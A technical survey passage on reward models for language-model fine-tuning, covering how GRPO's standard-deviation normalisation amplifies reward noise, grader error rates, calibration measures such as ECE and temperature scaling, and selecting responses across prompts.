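The theorems on reward variance concern an objective that uses the raw scores. GRPO, however, divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor in a prompt's scores.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how GRPO and two of its variants treat the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, which makes its advantages the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor. DAPO changes which groups are used in the update.

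Dividing by the standard deviation changes what makes a reward model useful. In the model above, the rise in mean quality becomes proportional to

g′ · σ_q² / √Var[r] = σ_q · ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality among the policy's responses (own derivation). It depends only on the ratio of signal to error, g′σ_q / s. For the two reward models in the table, the relative rise in quality is now 0.35 and 0.12, so the first is almost three times as good. If quality and errors are normally distributed, on-policy accuracy determines ρ completely, by the arcsine formula given earlier. Under GRPO, then, on-policy accuracy should predict the speed of learning better than reward variance does, as long as the errors behave like random noise.

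#### How division amplifies errors

The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is that it gives every prompt the same influence, including prompts on which the reward model can barely tell the responses apart. For the reward model with slope 1 and error 0.5, error makes up 20% of the reward variance on a prompt where the quality of the policy's responses has a standard deviation of 1, and 99% on a prompt where that standard deviation is 0.05. Without division, a typical advantage on the second prompt is 45% as large as on the first. Division makes the two equally large, so the second prompt influences the policy as much as the first, even though its reward differences are almost entirely noise (own calculation).

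Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, made the same argument and tested it by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley–Terry reward model and eight responses per prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares the policy's responses with a reference model's, the policy's win rate was 48.7% with the division and 52.6% without it. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, removing the division raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%. In mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong without error, the division made little difference.

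That contrast fits the explanation, but dropping the division also changes how strong the reward is relative to the KL penalty, which could account for part of the gain. The team repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favoured variety. The AlpacaEval result improved with both, but the creative writing result fell by 0.9 points with one of them.

An error can also reverse the direction of an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses a GRPO group in which a judge's random errors are added to the true rewards. A response better than the group's average gets a negative advantage if the errors outweigh its lead. In a group of eight, a response whose quality is one standard deviation from the average gets an advantage with the wrong sign 14% of the time with the first reward model in the table and 39% of the time with the second (own calculation). Dividing by the standard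 deviation doesn't correct these mistakes because it cannot change a sign.

#### Right-or-wrong rewards

The picture is more reassuring when the reward can only be 0 or 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies graders that sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject right ones. What matters is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

If J is positive, the policy still moves towards correct answers, only more slowly. If J is negative, it moves towards wrong ones.

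El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that grader errors also lower the success rate at which training settles, although it stays above the starting rate. The size of the drop depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the policy starts with a success rate of 50% and the grader makes 10% errors of each kind. By their formula, training with a KL coefficient of 1 settles at about 88%, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect grader. With a coefficient of 0.2, it settles above 99.99% (own calculation). Under a weak penalty, the errors mostly slow training. They also estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected the policy updates accordingly, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

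Both analyses treat each error as a fresh random event, so their results are too optimistic for a typical reward model, whose errors a policy can learn to exploit.

Dividing by the standard deviation is also safer with right-or-wrong rewards because they can't produce near-ties like the clustered scores of Viswanathan and colleagues. In a group of eight, the scores are either all the same, which gives no update, or have a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.50. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that fractional rewards have no such minimum. They trained language models to recommend films, with a reward based on how many people had suggested each title. If one list in a group contains a film that one of 40 people named and the other lists contain no match, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the film.

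One of their training runs with this averaged reward broke down, and the policy's KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But after the team controlled the length of the lists, a different model did as well with the averaged reward as with a 0-or-1 reward. For that model, dividing by the group's standard deviation helped with both kinds of reward. Extreme amplification is therefore a worst case, and the division can be worth keeping.

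#### Does reward variance still matter under GRPO?

Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, using the four public reward models on the three policies with about a billion parameters. The best reward model again depended on the policy. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised the ground truth reward by 0.131, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised it by only 0.067. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better, with a gain of 0.159 against 0.150. On Llama-3.2-1B, the gains from all four were too close to rank them. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, produced the largest gain in its own score on all three policies but never the largest gain in ground truth reward.

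These runs are a weak test of whether variance matters after division, because the team sampled only two responses per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with a group of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The update then depends on which response scored higher, regardless of the size of the gap, so the imaginary Even, Stretched and Squeezed reward models would all train the policy identically. The public reward models' different results in these runs must come from how they ordered the policy's responses.

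The GRPO runs also left out the compressed version of ArmoRM. Dividing by the standard deviation would undo the compression, except for the small effect of a constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the model's disadvantage should mostly disappear. Running GRPO with this model and larger groups would show whether low variance is harmful in itself or only when training uses raw scores.

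Dividing by the standard deviation can't help when a reward model gives responses nearly equal scores because it barely distinguishes between them. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where two popular reward models give very similar scores to all images for the same prompt. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into large advantages, so training keeps pushing the image model toward small increases in score while the images get worse. GRPO therefore makes the model learn the wrong things quickly, when it would have learned slowly from raw scores.

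A developer could drop low-variance prompts before the update, as Wang and colleagues did, but this works only if the variance reflects real differences in response quality. Their rewards came largely from whether the agent succeeded at its task. With a learned reward model, the same filter could keep prompts on which the model makes large errors and discard prompts on which it correctly scores the responses as equally good.

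## Calibration of reward scores

Dividing by the group's standard deviation discards the size of the gaps between scores. How much information this loses depends on how accurate the sizes were. A reward model has good probability calibration if the preference probabilities implied by the gaps match how often people prefer each response. For example, people choose the favoured response in about 80% of the pairs for which the scores imply a probability of 80%.

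Psychometricians use the word differently. For them, calibrating items means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination, as Land and Bikel did for preference benchmarks.

### Repairing an overconfident reward model

Suppose a reward model scores one response two points above another. This implies a preference probability of σ(2), or 88%. If people prefer the higher-scoring response in only 70% of such pairs, the reward model is overconfident. A 70% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so the scores are 2/0.847 = 2.36 times too far apart. Dividing every score by 2.36 brings the implied probability for these pairs down to 70%. It doesn't change the sign of any score difference, so pairwise accuracy stays the same.

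This repair is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for models that score individual steps of reasoning, where developers choose the temperature that minimises a calibration measure on held-out data. The paper also describes isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function and so can correct errors of any shape, provided that higher scores still mean higher probabilities.

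For pairs, however, a correction other than dividing all score differences by the same number may be impossible to reproduce by changing the scores. Suppose a reward model gives responses A, B and C the scores 4, 2 and 0. People prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores that fit the first two figures imply 84% for the third (own calculation), so no three scores can match all of them. The model itself is wrong in such a case.

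### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration over many pairs, researchers sort the pairs by implied probability into bins, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ over bins (n_bin / n) · | observed frequency − mean implied probability |,

where n_bin is the number of pairs in the bin and n is the total. The table extends the example to 1,000 pairs.

| Score gap | Pairs | Implied probability | Observed frequency | Implied after dividing by 2.36 |
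|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 73% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 600 | 88% | 70% | 70% |

The ECE is 0.4 · 0.13 + 0.6 · 0.18 = 0.16 before the division and almost zero after it. Pair accuracy is 66% in both cases.

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the implied probability. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it for probabilities above 50%. Each pair can appear twice, since an 88% chance for A over B is also a 12% chance for B over A. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, includes both orderings of each pair. The diagrams in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) cover only half of the probability range, because every pair in the paper's data lists the preferred item second.

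A low ECE doesn't make a reward model useful. A model that gives every response the same score implies 50% for every pair. If each pair appears in both orders, the observed frequency is also 50%, so the ECE is zero. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) therefore report ECE but judge reward models by measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The Brier score depends on both how well calibrated a model is and how well it tells responses apart. ECE is also noisy in small samples. In a bin of 50 pairs with a true frequency of 70%, chance alone moves the observed frequency by about five percentage points on average (own calculation).

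### When calibration can change a policy

Best-of-N selection ignores calibration errors that leave the order of the responses intact. Policy-gradient training does use the gaps, but it can still absorb some errors. For each prompt, the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the starting policy, β is the strength of the penalty (λ in the first section), and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the ratio r/β matters, so multiplying all scores and β by the same number changes nothing. Training on the overconfident scores with β = 0.1 has the same optimum as training on the repaired scores with β = 0.042. Developers usually choose β by trying several values, which corrects a uniform error of scale without anyone measuring calibration. But a study that trains with several reward models at one fixed β can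 mistake a difference in scale for a difference in quality.

No single β can correct a scale that varies between prompts. Suppose the policy writes a better and a worse response equally often on every prompt, and the correct gap is always 1. The reward model's gap is correct on half of the prompts but inflated to 2.36 on the other half. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the better response 73% of the time on the first half and 91% on the second, for an average of 82%. With correct gaps and a smaller β, the same total KL divergence would give 84% on all prompts (own calculation), so this large error lowers the average by only about 2 percentage points.

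Errors that vary with quality can do more harm, because they can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a policy can approach a task in two ways. The cautious approach always produces a decent response, while the ambitious one produces an excellent response half of the time and a bad one otherwise. If the calibrated scores for bad, decent and excellent responses are 0, 2 and 3, the cautious approach averages 2 and the ambitious one 1.5. If a reward model instead scores excellent responses at 5, the ambitious average rises to 2.5 and training will favour that approach, even though the reward model orders all three kinds of response correctly.

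The same concern applies to other training methods that use the sizes of the scores. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes one that turns the scores of several candidates into a target distribution for the policy. The paper acknowledges that this makes the method more sensitive to calibration than methods that use only the order of a pair, and leaves robustness tests for future work.

Even when reward scores are perfectly calibrated, the gap between two responses measures how widely people agree on which is better, which may differ from how much more it benefits them. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a typo, the gap is 4.6. If 70% prefer an answer with much better advice, because the rest dislike its tone, the gap is only 0.85.

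### Calibration on reward benchmarks

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt has four responses, so they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two competitors:

P(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ).

Their appendix omits the exponentials from the formula, but the formula needs them to yield valid probabilities because reward scores can be negative. They pooled the four probabilities from every prompt into ten bins and left out the Ties domain.

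Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. Calibration was most closely related to the overall leaderboard score, though imperfectly. Among the domains, the relation was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in focus and safety, whereas a small error in mathematics can make the whole answer wrong.

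Part of this relation comes from how ECE is calculated. If a reward model's scores are so far apart that the top-scored response gets a probability near 100% on every prompt, its ECE is half its error rate (own derivation). A model with 70% accuracy then has an ECE of 0.15 and one with 80% accuracy has 0.10, so the ECE adds no information beyond accuracy. If the scores are nearly equal, all four responses get a probability of about 25%. All predictions then fall into one bin, where the observed frequency is also 25%, so the ECE is near zero whether the model's ranking is perfect or random.

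*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, such as training several small scoring heads and measuring how much they disagree. All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench for the two base models it examines most closely, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller model gave many probabilities near 50% and was slightly overconfident when it gave more extreme ones. These results may be better than usual, because *RewardUQ* favoured training settings with an ECE below 0.05 on validation data.

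The four methods also give upper and lower bounds for each preference probability. Their calibration error was below 0.01, but this measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would easily score well. The study therefore also counted how often a model was confidently right or confidently wrong. No method was best across all datasets and model sizes.

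*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. A second version, trained with extra labels, learns to rate bad responses 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. The calibration error, measured on these three quality levels rather than on preferences between pairs, was 26.7% for the untrained language model, 10.6% for the first version and 5.2% for the second. Although the second version was better calibrated, it ranked the pairs in RewardBench slightly less accurately than the first, at 88.9% against 91.3%.

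None of these three studies trained a policy with the reward models it measured. Thies and colleagues list the effect on fine-tuning as future work, and *RewardUQ* left policies out to study the uncertainty estimates on their own.

### Policies trained with uncertainty estimates or calibrated rewards

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained policies in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model takes two responses together and estimates the difference in quality between them. It also estimates its uncertainty, which is higher for pairs unlike its training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate language-model judge. On RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44% to the judge raised this to 81.9%, while sending the same number at random raised it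 to 77.1%.

The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO and four responses per prompt. The table shows the results on three benchmarks in which language models judge the policy's answers.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, most uncertain | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
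| 6.4%, random | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| 9.0%, most uncertain | 28.9 | 26.34 | 7.63 |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7 | 25.14 | 7.41 |
| 18.3%, most uncertain | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty gave a better policy than choosing them at random in eight of the nine comparisons. The differences are small, and the paper's table has no error bars.

This experiment supports using uncertainty to find likely mistakes, but it doesn't test calibration. Which pairs go to the judge depends only on which uncertainties exceed the threshold, so stretching the uncertainty scale and moving the threshold to match would select the same pairs.

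Scale may still have affected the results in another way. The judge only labels one response as better or the pair as tied, and the team converted every win into the same large score gap. Sending a few randomly chosen pairs to the judge lowered the Arena-Hard result below that of the reward model alone, although the judge is more accurate. This drop could be due to chance or to mixing two sources of scores without putting them on a common scale.

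Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest to a direct test. Their reward is the estimated probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then trained Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO, which keeps the scale of the rewards. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model as their reward model. They calibrated this judge the same way, but took its probabilities from the language model's ordinary next-word predictions.

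On 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the first reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, about half the comparison judge's 0.141. Training with the first reward raised the policy's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% from training with the correct answers. Random rewards added only 0.65 points. The better-calibrated reward did not produce a clearly better policy than the comparison judge did, and the authors describe the hypothesis that includes this advantage as only "partly" supported.

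Even a clear advantage would have been hard to attribute to calibration, because the first reward also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably at every level of difficulty. In addition, the company that built the reward model produced the study.

The reward's calibration varied across prompts. On 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the mean reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A policy trained only on these problems reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the correct answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence for the argument that errors matter when they vary between prompts.

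### Comparing scores across prompts

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still give scores that aren't comparable across prompts, because the Bradley–Terry model allows a constant to be added to all of a prompt's scores, as Xu and colleagues point out. This constant cancels against the normalizing term Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy.

The constant does matter to a developer who wants to keep the best responses from a large dataset, for instance as training examples. Suppose people rate two responses to one prompt 4 and 3, and two responses to another prompt 2 and 1. A reward model scores the first pair 1 and 0, and the second pair 5 and 4. It orders both pairs correctly, but a developer who keeps the higher-scoring half of the four responses will keep the two worst.

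*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes a test of how well reward scores select good responses across prompts. A developer pools the responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share, usually the top 30% by score, and uses outside labels to compute the average quality of the kept responses. The test reports accuracy within prompts as a separate result.

Their main dataset is the HelpSteer validation set, which has 378 prompts with four responses each. Each response has one person's helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4. A random selection of 454 responses, or 30%, has an average rating of 2.83, and the highest possible average for that many responses is 3.73. Selections by six public reward models average between 3.20 and 3.33.

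#### Training with and without prompt means

To find out whether a reward model can learn to compare prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same model on ratings of four responses per prompt. The training loss for each prompt splits into two parts:

loss = error in the differences between responses + (mean score − target mean)².

The first version used the prompt's true mean rating as the target. The second used the mean rating of a randomly chosen other prompt, and the third left out the second term. All three used the same base model, training prompts and number of updates. The team trained each version five times at two sizes and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

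| Model size | Pair accuracy, true means | Pair accuracy, no means | Gain in selected rating from true means over no means (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 73.4% | 74.2% | 0.095 (0.050 to 0.139) |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.118 (0.072 to 0.160) |

The version without means had the highest pair accuracy of the three at both sizes, but it selected lower-rated responses than the version with true means, so a developer who chose by pair accuracy would pick the wrong model for this task. The version with true means also beat the one with randomly assigned means by 0.122 points at the smaller size and 0.111 at the larger, so the benefit came from the information in the means rather than from the extra term in the loss.

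In a second experiment, on pairs from HelpSteer2, the larger model trained with true means chose responses rated 0.180 points higher than those chosen by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This comparison is less controlled because the two models were trained with different settings.

#### Subtracting prompt means

The team also changed the scores of existing reward models without retraining them. For each prompt, they had two small language models write six responses each, then subtracted the mean score of these twelve from the score of each of the four original responses. This does not change how the four responses rank within a prompt.

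The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The change equals

share of the selection replaced × (mean rating of new responses − mean rating of removed ones).

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses averaged 2.65 and the removed ones 3.31, so the average of the selection fell by 0.50 · (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33 points. The responses selected by two closed language models used as judges also got worse after the subtraction, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

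The mean score for each prompt therefore contained useful information, even in reward models whose training on pairs had never required it. Differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variance in the HelpSteer ratings. Most of the gap between the six selections and the best possible one also comes from how many responses they take from each prompt. With the order within each prompt fixed, choosing better numbers could raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06. These figures treat one person's rating of each response as the truth, so they include some noise that no reward model could predict.

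The effect also appeared on other tasks. On a task where a program checked whether responses followed precise instructions, subtracting the means lowered the share of selected responses that passed by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. On news summaries, it reduced coverage of important facts for five of the six reward models.

A reward model's mean score for a prompt can be useful even if it is inaccurate. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but almost none of the variance in human ratings. A fixed cutoff can therefore keep a very different share of responses on new data. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

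It is still unclear whether better selection also leads to better policies. In a preliminary experiment, the team filtered a dataset once with the original scores and once with the adjusted ones, then trained a policy on each selection with DPO. The selections differed substantially, but neither judge preferred one policy to the other. The experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference, because both policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with their starting model. The judges were also unreliable. When the team swapped the order of the two answers, one judge gave the same verdict on at most 27% of prompts and the other on at most 12%.
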